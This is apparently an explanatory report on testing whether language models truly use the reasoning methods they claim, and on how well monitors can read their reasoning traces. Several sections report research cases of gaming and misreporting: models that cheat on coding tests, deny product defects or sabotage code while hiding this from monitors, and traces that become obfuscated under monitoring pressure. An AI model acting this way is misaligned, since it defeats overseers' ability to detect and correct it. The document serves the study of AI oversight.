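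The researchers don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer low ceilings might also train it to report that preference. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simple example of such a side effect. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer a set of prompts with randomly assigned words. When they asked what its first word would be in answer to one of these prompts, a question not used in training, it tended to give the assigned word. Training had apparently linked the word to the prompt, so the model produced it for either question.

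A report that comes from stored knowledge can still be useful, because it may correctly describe how a model usually decides. But "I ruled out the other diagnoses" is a claim about one patient, and a stored description would be the same whether or not the model ruled them out for that patient.

### Accurate reports can arrive late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new weights accurately. In a further run with that model, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, while its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Gemma 4 showed the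 same difference between a small and a large model, but without the delay between learning to choose and learning to report.

The two Qwen checkpoints are useful for testing tests because they behave almost alike and differ mainly in whether their reports are true. When Atkinson and colleagues disabled the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the model with accurate reports stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the other. They suspect the network's existing machinery for putting information into words can only use what is available early enough.

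A follow-up experiment supports this. The 14-billion-parameter model could not report accurately after training that changed all 40 of its layers, but its reports were much better when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20. The way someone plants a rule can therefore determine whether the model can describe it, so planted rules may not behave like naturally learned ones.

They also built a check that doesn't require reading the report. It measures how much each part of the changes made by training contributes to choosing and to reporting, then calculates how similar the two patterns are. Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so the check is better at telling the groups apart than at classifying individual models. Some accurate reporters scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest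 that these models may have reached a true description through a process unrelated to their choices.

### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the addition study, planted a temporary thought in a model instead of a lasting rule. He recorded the model's internal activity after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one.

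A "yes" from Claude is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" is almost no evidence that there wasn't one. Even when Claude was right, it may have invented the rest of its description. For example, it sometimes added that the thought felt unnaturally intense, which the experiment couldn't confirm.

In another experiment, which is closer to asking a model how it reached an answer, Lindsey made an unrelated word, such as "bread", appear as Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's internal activity before the reply, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Its answer depended on a real internal state, as a good report should, but the reason it gave was false.

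Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the detection result may show less than it seems to. In the original test, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model could pass by noticing that something was odd. The researchers added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Claude's pattern on the original test, but they also labelled many of the obsession trials as injections. When the models were given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude, so Claude may do better.

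### Which internal contents a model can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later studied what distinguishes the contents a model can report from the rest. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the internal pattern that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They call the set of combinations of a few such patterns the J-space. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby".

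They then split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger outside part did so in 5%. The model therefore seems unable to report most of what it represents.

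Some intermediate steps are in the reportable part. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared although the word was in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. If Claude said it had thought of a spider, it could be reporting a step it had used.

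Other processing bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French but went on writing in fluent Spanish. Both tasks used its knowledge of the language, but only naming it drew on the reportable copy. When the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but Claude still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Apparently it could choose an option without any step it could report. If it then said it had eliminated the other options, that explanation would have to come from something other than the process that chose the answer.

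In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that Claude's false account of carrying the 1 may be a case of this, but they add that the evidence for such a split is not yet sufficient. The technique also finds single words rather than procedures, and a method is a procedure. While Claude worked out 3² − 2 in its head, "nine" appeared and then "seven". This shows the intermediate result but not whether Claude multiplied 3 by 3 or remembered the square.

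A model's answer to "How did you do that?" can therefore suggest which method to test first, but it isn't enough by itself to establish which method the model used. The answer deserves more weight when the model names an intermediate result than when it names a procedure. Plunkett and colleagues likewise propose treating models' self-reports as hypotheses to investigate.

### Scoring a check

A tester can treat any source of evidence about a method, including the model's own answer, as a check and measure two rates for it. The *detection rate* is the share of false method claims that the check flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of true claims that it flags. To measure them, the tester runs the check on models whose method is known, some of which name their real method and some of which name a rival.

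Anthropic also examined a model trained to sabotage code. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space even on ordinary requests, and nothing similar appeared in an unmodified model. This is encouraging, but two models are too few to show how often the technique would miss a model trained to sabotage code or wrongly flag an honest one.

Both rates matter because a test can catch most false claims and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 method claims are false, and a test catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 80 false claims and 90 true ones, so only 47% of its flags are right. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because there are nine true claims for every false one. If half of the claims were false, 89% of the test's flags would be right.

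Bayes' rule gives the same result. A flag is eight times as likely for a false claim as for a true one (0.8 ÷ 0.1), so it raises the odds that a claim is false from 1:9 to 8:9.

The rates are uncertain if the tester has few known cases. If a test wrongly flags 5 of 50 true claims, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. With the detection rate still at 80%, between about 30% and 69% of the flags in the example would be correct.

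A second test can help a great deal, for example if it has the same two rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

| Result | False claims | True claims | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the claim | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Only one flags it | 32 | 162 | 16% |
| Neither flags it | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |

A claim that both tests flag is very likely to be false, but a tester who acts only on these claims catches 64 of the false ones instead of 80.

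### Why tests make the same mistakes

Real tests rarely make independent mistakes, because the same thing can cause errors in several of them. A model that silently corrects errors will appear to ignore its trace whether the tester changes a number, reverses a step or inserts a false premise. A hard problem can make answers erratic under every test. If the second test also flags half of the 90 true claims that the first wrongly flagged, and 64 of the 80 false claims that the first correctly flagged, only 59% of the claims flagged by both tests are false.

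Sometimes two tests overlap by design. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 traces from the hint tests on 12 open models. The first searched for set phrases, and 74.4% of the traces passed. The second ran the same search and then had a panel of language models review the traces that failed, which raised the pass rate to 82.6%. Every trace that passes the first classifier also passes the second, so agreement between the two on those traces adds no evidence.

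Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, passed 69.7%. Its disagreements with the combined procedure were systematic. On the professor hints, where the two differed most, the combined procedure passed 883 traces that Claude failed, while Claude passed only 2 that the combined procedure failed. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve under the combined procedure and seventh under Claude.

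Tests that rely on different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. A text edit and a comparison of internal patterns make a better pair than two text edits, though a very unusual problem could still make both fail. The tester can measure how often two tests fail together by running both on the same known-method models and counting each combination of results, as in the table above, instead of assuming that the tests are independent.

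### When checks disagree

When checks disagree, the tester should first ask whether they measure the same thing. A trace can contain a complete process of elimination that the answer doesn't depend on, so a check of the text and a check of reliance can disagree and both be right. A majority vote is a poor way to settle a disagreement, since three versions of one test would outvote a single better test. Averaging is no better. In Young's study, the average of the three pass rates would be about 76%, which describes neither how often the traces mentioned the hint nor how often they gave it as a reason.

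If the checks do measure the same thing, the tester can use the counts from known-method models. In the table, a claim that one test flags and the other doesn't has a 16% chance of being false, up only slightly from 10% before testing, so the tester needs more evidence. The known cases should also resemble the case being tested. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports that metric-based detection of unfaithful traces fails where models get the answer wrong, so error rates from problems a model solves may not apply to problems it gets wrong.

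A disagreement can also point to a method not on the tester's list. Suppose a model says it used Bayes' rule in the disease example. When the tester changes the base rate in the question, the answer changes exactly as Bayes' rule predicts. When the tester changes the base rate only in the trace, the answer stays at 9%. The first result supports the model's claim, and the second seems to count against it. Both make sense if the model applies Bayes' rule to the base rate in the question and ignores the copy in its trace. Deleting the base rate from the question, as in the earlier test with this example, would show whether the model can use the copy at all.

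## What method checks add to the supervision of reasoning

Developers already supervise how models reason, though they rarely test whether a model used the method it names. *Process-based oversight* means judging a model by how it reasons as well as by what it answers. In training, a developer rewards good reasoning steps. Once the model is in use, a person or a second model reads its reasoning traces for signs of trouble.

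### Rewarding steps and reading traces

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding a model's reasoning steps with rewarding only its final answer in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. On school mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer produced about as many right answers as rewarding the steps, and needed fewer human labels. But some of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. The best earlier results had reasoning errors in 14.0% of solutions with a correct answer. The researchers reduced this to 3.4%, which required feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback.

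Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) then used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a reward model on about 800,000 individual steps that people had labelled. The model scored many candidate solutions to each problem, and the highest-scoring one was correct for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

In both studies, the labels apply to the text the model writes. A labeller who approves "6+9=15, carry the 1" is right about the arithmetic, whether or not the network computed the sum by carrying. Training on such labels may also lead a model to rely on its written steps, but the labels don't measure whether it does.

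People who read traces while a model is in use are in the same position. They want to know whether the model is cheating, lying or about to do damage, and the trace often shows this. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors with access to traces outperform those that see only a model's actions, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from competing AI companies, universities and government institutes, calls monitoring traces a new and fragile opportunity.

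They hoped to preserve *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what the observer can see. It is a weaker property than faithfulness and easier to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). It scored only traces from hard problems that the tested model had solved. All five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, scored above 95% of the maximum on both.

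Emmons and colleagues state that these scores do not measure faithfulness. A trace with a sound elimination would get full marks for coverage even if the model had recognised the answer immediately.

### What a verified method adds

Suppose two models each get 95% of a hospital's diagnoses right, and both write good explanations that rule out the alternatives. One actually reaches its diagnosis by elimination, while the other recognises the typical picture of each disease. Neither step labels nor a monitor would distinguish them, because their traces read equally well. They will behave differently when a patient has a common disease in an unusual form, or when two diseases look alike and a single test result excludes one. A hospital that knows which method each model uses can predict which one will struggle with those patients.

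The recognising model also gets right answers by a shortcut. Outcome rewards and rewards for correct steps both count all of those answers as successes. A method check can catch the shortcut before the hospital encounters cases where the shortcut fails.

Checking a sample of explanations also helps readers decide how much to rely on the ones they haven't tested. Suppose a model says it reaches diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. If checks show that it did so in nearly all the sampled cases of one kind, a doctor has some reason to rely on the next explanation of that kind she reads. If it rarely did, she should give such explanations little weight, even when they are well argued. She still has to judge whether the medical claims are correct, since a model can use the method it names and rule out the right diagnosis because it relies on a false claim about it.

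### Auditing a sample of cases

Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose among four diagnoses in each of 10,000 cases a month, and its stated method is always to rule out the other three. Auditors draw 100 cases at random. For each rejected diagnosis, they find the result that excluded it, such as a clear scan, and change that result in both the patient's notes and the trace so that they still match. They then cut the trace right after the changed result and let the model continue.

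A model that uses elimination should now hesitate or split its answers, as it should when a tester adds a second correct option, while one that recognised a typical picture should repeat its original answer. As controls, the auditors run each case once with the trace merely reworded and once with no change, which brings the total to five versions of each case.

| | One continuation per version | Ten continuations per version |
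|---|---|---|
| Extra runs per case | 5 | 50 |
| Extra runs for 100 cases | 500 | 5,000 |
| Compared with the month's 10,000 ordinary runs | 5% | 50% |
| What the auditors learn | How often the method holds across cases | Also whether it holds in a particular case |

Most audits can use the cheaper design, because the hospital wants to know about the model's explanations in general. With a fixed number of runs, auditors usually learn more from additional cases than from repeated runs of the same ones. Swaroop and colleagues also regenerate the trace only once for each step they replace. The runs start partway through a trace, so they cost less than complete ones. The human work may well cost more than the computing. At five minutes each, checking the 300 edited results would take a clinician 25 hours.

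Suppose the answer changes as predicted after 225 of the 300 edits, or 75%. The rate could still differ widely between kinds of case. It might be 90% (189 of 210 edits) in the 70 cases with a common disease, but only 40% (36 of 90) in the 30 with a rare one. Doctors could then give some weight to the model's eliminations for common diseases and treat those for rare diseases as unsupported. The 40% figure comes from only 30 patients, so the auditors should draw more rare cases before they rely on it.

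An audit also goes out of date. A new version of the model may use a different method, and the old version may too if the hospital starts sending it different cases. The auditors could rerun a small part of the sample after each update and repeat the whole audit only if the results change.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare misbehaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one case out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. A monitor that checks every trace has a chance to catch it, even without information about the model's method.

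### When an informative trace is enough

Such monitors may not need faithful traces. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses to plan and to remember intermediate results. If a task is too complex to do without the scratchpad, the model has to write something about it there. METR expects many dangerous kinds of reasoning, such as planning secret sabotage, to be this complex.

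To test the idea, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B math problems that the models could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. This version of the hint test differed in two ways. The models had to write out a number instead of choosing an option, which made lucky guesses very unlikely, and many of the 131 clues took work to use. For example, one clue was a note in a software project that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

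METR looked at 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't work out without a reasoning trace. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. METR's standard is lenient. In its example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this trace as faithful in a relaxed sense because it includes the whole calculation, even though the model gives a false account of where the calculation came from.

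METR then asked whether a monitor could tell that a model had used a clue. OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Its detection rate was still about 99% for clues so simple that the models needed no trace to understand them and often did not mention them. The monitor probably had an easy contrast to work with, because a real solution to a hard problem contains a derivation that leads to the answer. (If only one run in 100 used a clue, however, about four in five of the monitor's alarms would be false.)

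The experiment has other limits. The models often ignored the clues by default, so METR wrote a prompt, which it calls rather unnatural, to make them use the clues reliably. That prompt may also have made the models more open about using them. People hired or invited to write prompts that would hide the models' reasoning didn't overturn the results, but METR describes the amount of this testing as modest.

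An informative trace is enough when a monitor has to detect a known kind of behaviour that the model can't carry out without writing about it. To stop a coding agent from faking its test results, for example, a company needs a monitor that flags the behaviour in time, but it doesn't need to know whether the agent debugs by elimination.

The method matters when someone will use the explanation to judge a case that hasn't happened yet. A trace that rules out A, B and D lets an observer predict the answer C perfectly, whichever method produced it. But to predict what the model would do if B were also correct, the observer must know whether the model eliminates wrong options or recognises the right one. METR's monitor could separate two methods because they left different text, but elimination and recognition can leave the same text, particularly in a model that has learned that readers like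 to see alternatives ruled out.

### Rewarding the signs of a method

Developers can train a model to write that way. *CEDAR-GRPO* (August 2026) describes training models to infer the best explanation, such as the most likely cause of an event. The reward is the average of three scores: whether the answer is right, what share of the problem's details the trace connects to the chosen explanation, and whether the trace reasons from the evidence to the explanation. A language model assigns the last two. On 11 kinds of task not included in the training, four small open models scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than after training on correct answers alone.

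For one of these models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a second model acted as judge and counted reasoning moves that the training had not directly rewarded.

| Average number per trace | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained with *CEDAR-GRPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating a rival explanation | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Using a prior probability | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
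| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Hedging words | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |

More than a third of the rise in elimination also appeared when the reward depended only on the answer, while use of priors rose only with the fuller reward. But a judge counted these methods in the text, and nobody edited the eliminations to see whether the answers depended on them. Longer or more elaborate traces could also raise every count in the table. Elimination rose by 63%, backtracking by 58% and hedging by 57%, so the model may partly have learned a more expansive style.

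An appendix to the paper explains why the researchers did not reward some of these moves directly. They screened possible rewards for how easily a model could raise its score through style, length or formatting without reasoning better. Rewarding backtracking or hedging had a substantially higher risk, because a model can invent a mistake to correct or add "probably" to every sentence. Rewarding elimination seems to have the same problem, since a model could bring up absurd alternatives just to reject them.

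Even the rewards that passed the screening favour one way of writing. The instructions for judging direction class assuming an explanation and then checking whether it predicts the evidence as a logical flaw. But this is a sound way to eliminate a diagnosis ("if she had gallstones, the scan would show them"), and working out a likelihood for Bayes' rule requires the same step. A model could lose reward for writing out a sound method and learn to word it differently without changing how it reaches its answers.

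The paper lists the risk of circularity among its limitations, because language models judged the traces both during and after training, and it calls for human evaluation. Human readers would help assess the quality of the text. Testing whether the model now uses elimination more would require running the same edits on the model before and after training and comparing how often its answers follow the edits.

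### Penalising what a model writes

Penalties can do more damage than misdirected rewards. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its trace. With too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. A developer who looked only at the traces would have thought the model was cheating less. The researchers therefore advise against strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

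Training could also make method claims less reliable. If a developer penalised traces containing "I guessed", the model could learn to stop guessing or to leave it out of the trace, and the second is often easier to learn. The traces would then contain fewer admissions of guessing, and each named method would be weaker evidence of what the model did. Testers should therefore ask whether anyone scored the traces in training, and on what criteria.

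Pressure on traces doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure would make traces less informative, and it aims to avoid grading them. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

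Traces may need protection even when training rewards only outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways such training can change them. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may also make its reasoning look safe. Because a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace that came before it. The paper proposes a remedy for each and reports better monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training.

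However, ordinary training sometimes makes traces more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports such gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The gains were negligible when the training problems were very hard, and traces were consistently less monitorable on harder test problems. The paper suggests that the model comes to reason in narrower, more predictable ways. That would make its behaviour easier to anticipate but wouldn't show that the model relies on what it writes.

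### Training for informative traces

Swaroop and colleagues have tried to train that reliance directly. They score a step by how much less likely the answer becomes after they replace the step with an irrelevant fact, and they use these scores to choose training data. They keep traces in which the replacement disrupted the reasoning, and train the model on the text that follows the replaced step. Across three small models and three benchmarks, the average score rose by between 48% and 1,722%. The largest percentages come from yes-or-no questions, where the scores started close to zero. For Qwen3-8B, the score on these questions rose from 0.09 to 0.45, which means that replacing a step made the original answer about 1.6 times less likely after training, compared with 1.1 times before.

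Swaroop and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy across the three models. However, Mistral 7B scored 41% on one set of school mathematics problems after this training, compared with 50% for a version trained only on final answers.

A more basic problem is that the method trains models on continuations that an irrelevant fact has diverted, then scores them by how much irrelevant facts divert them. A model could improve its score by learning not to correct mistakes, even though correcting a mistake is also a way of using the trace. The test that removes a step and everything after it is less open to this objection, because it inserts nothing false. Scores on that test also rose, from 3.47 to 4.66 for Qwen3-8B on the mathematics problems, so some of the gain is probably real.

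Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for carrying information about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for one of them is

reward = [log p(output | its own trace) − log(average of p(output | trace) over all the traces)] ÷ length of the output

Every probability here also depends on the prompt. Suppose the model writes four traces about whether to treat a patient, and the one-word output "treat" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 after the other three. The average of the four probabilities is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If "treat" were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be zero, because the trace would make no difference.

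A model could also earn this reward by developing a private code, in which a harmless phrase stands for a particular output. To discourage this, a second term penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given trace. The training uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to evade one.

The researchers tested this training on models whose traces had been deliberately made less informative. One model had learned to deny product defects to customers and to hide this in its reasoning. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations before the training and 24.5% after, and the share of denials that a monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

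Another model had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, while hiding this from a monitor. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, but the share of cheating solutions fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, so undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%.

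Much of this improvement came from a change in the model's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues swapped traces between the old and new versions of the coding model and found that the new version did better mainly because it wrote traces that the old version would also have turned into correct code. The training mostly replaced dishonest reasoning with honest reasoning, though the cheating that remained was also easier to detect.

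One of their measures comes close to testing whether the final answer depends on the reasoning steps. The researchers cut traces at successive points and looked for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They tested an OpenAI open model that had earlier learned to write short traces. On hard science questions, 37.4% of its traces contained at least one such stretch before the new training and 41.9% did afterward, a difference small enough to be chance. The monitors' performance therefore improved much more than the answers' measured dependence on the reasoning did. All of these are controlled experiments, and the researchers say the benefits may not extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

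In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how added information in a prompt affects them. They wrote pairs of prompts with and without a medical finding, a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive, and tried three kinds of training. In the first, a copy of the model sees extra guidance and writes traces that explain what it did with the information. The model then learns to imitate those traces without the guidance. In the second, the guided copy gives feedback on traces that the model writes itself. The third rewards traces that language-model judges approve of, which is the kind of grading OpenAI tries to avoid. All three generally made the models easier to monitor.

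They also corrected the usual way of scoring such tests. In the earlier example, a model gives the suggested answer on 30 of 100 questions with a hint and on 5 without it, so the hint caused at least 25 of the 30. Suppose it caused exactly 25, and a monitor detects the hint's influence in 24 of the 30 traces. The monitor may have caught 24 of the 25 real cases (96%), or it may have flagged all 5 of the others and only 19 of the real ones (76%). The standard score uses the higher figure. In one test of a small Qwen model, training raised the standard score by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower figure by 6.22. The standard score alone would therefore have shown an improvement that may not be real.

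Training a model to mention what influenced its answer could make its method claims more complete, but it could also teach the model to mention influences whether or not they were real. Testers can check which happened by adding information to the prompt that has no effect on the answer. A model that reports real influences should report that it did not use the information, while one that has only learned to include such mentions will credit the information anyway.

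### Whether traces are becoming less useful

These attempts have become more urgent because newer models may need their traces less. Early in 2026 the evidence was fairly reassuring. In March, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told to, which suggested they would also struggle to hide things from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning.

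By September, evaluations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found that the model's reasoning traces contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra often writes shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and that it writes empty or nearly empty traces more often. OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused the decline, which coincided with a greater ability to do tasks without writing out any reasoning.

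Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where such changes come from. It used two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models reason better without a trace if their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace, which is less reassuring than the result from March. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they get more intelligent.

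*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post, collects further evidence that models that predict text better also reason better without a written trace. If so, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because better text prediction is a main aim of initial training.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reached a similar conclusion from its own evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned of the risk in May. This finding covers more than traces, because the institute counts a model as monitorable if monitors can catch it using any available evidence, including its actions.

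The high scores that Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 don't contradict this, because the team measured traces only on problems hard enough to require written reasoning. Fewer problems require it as a model gets better at reasoning without a trace. METR's argument likewise holds only for behaviour that a model can't manage without the scratchpad, and the range of such behaviour shrinks as models improve.

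Whether a model needs its trace to answer affects which method checks a tester can use. If it doesn't, editing the trace will more often leave the answer unchanged, and if the trace is empty, there is nothing to edit. The tester can still change the problem and compare the answers, because that requires only the model's answers, and a developer can look inside the network.
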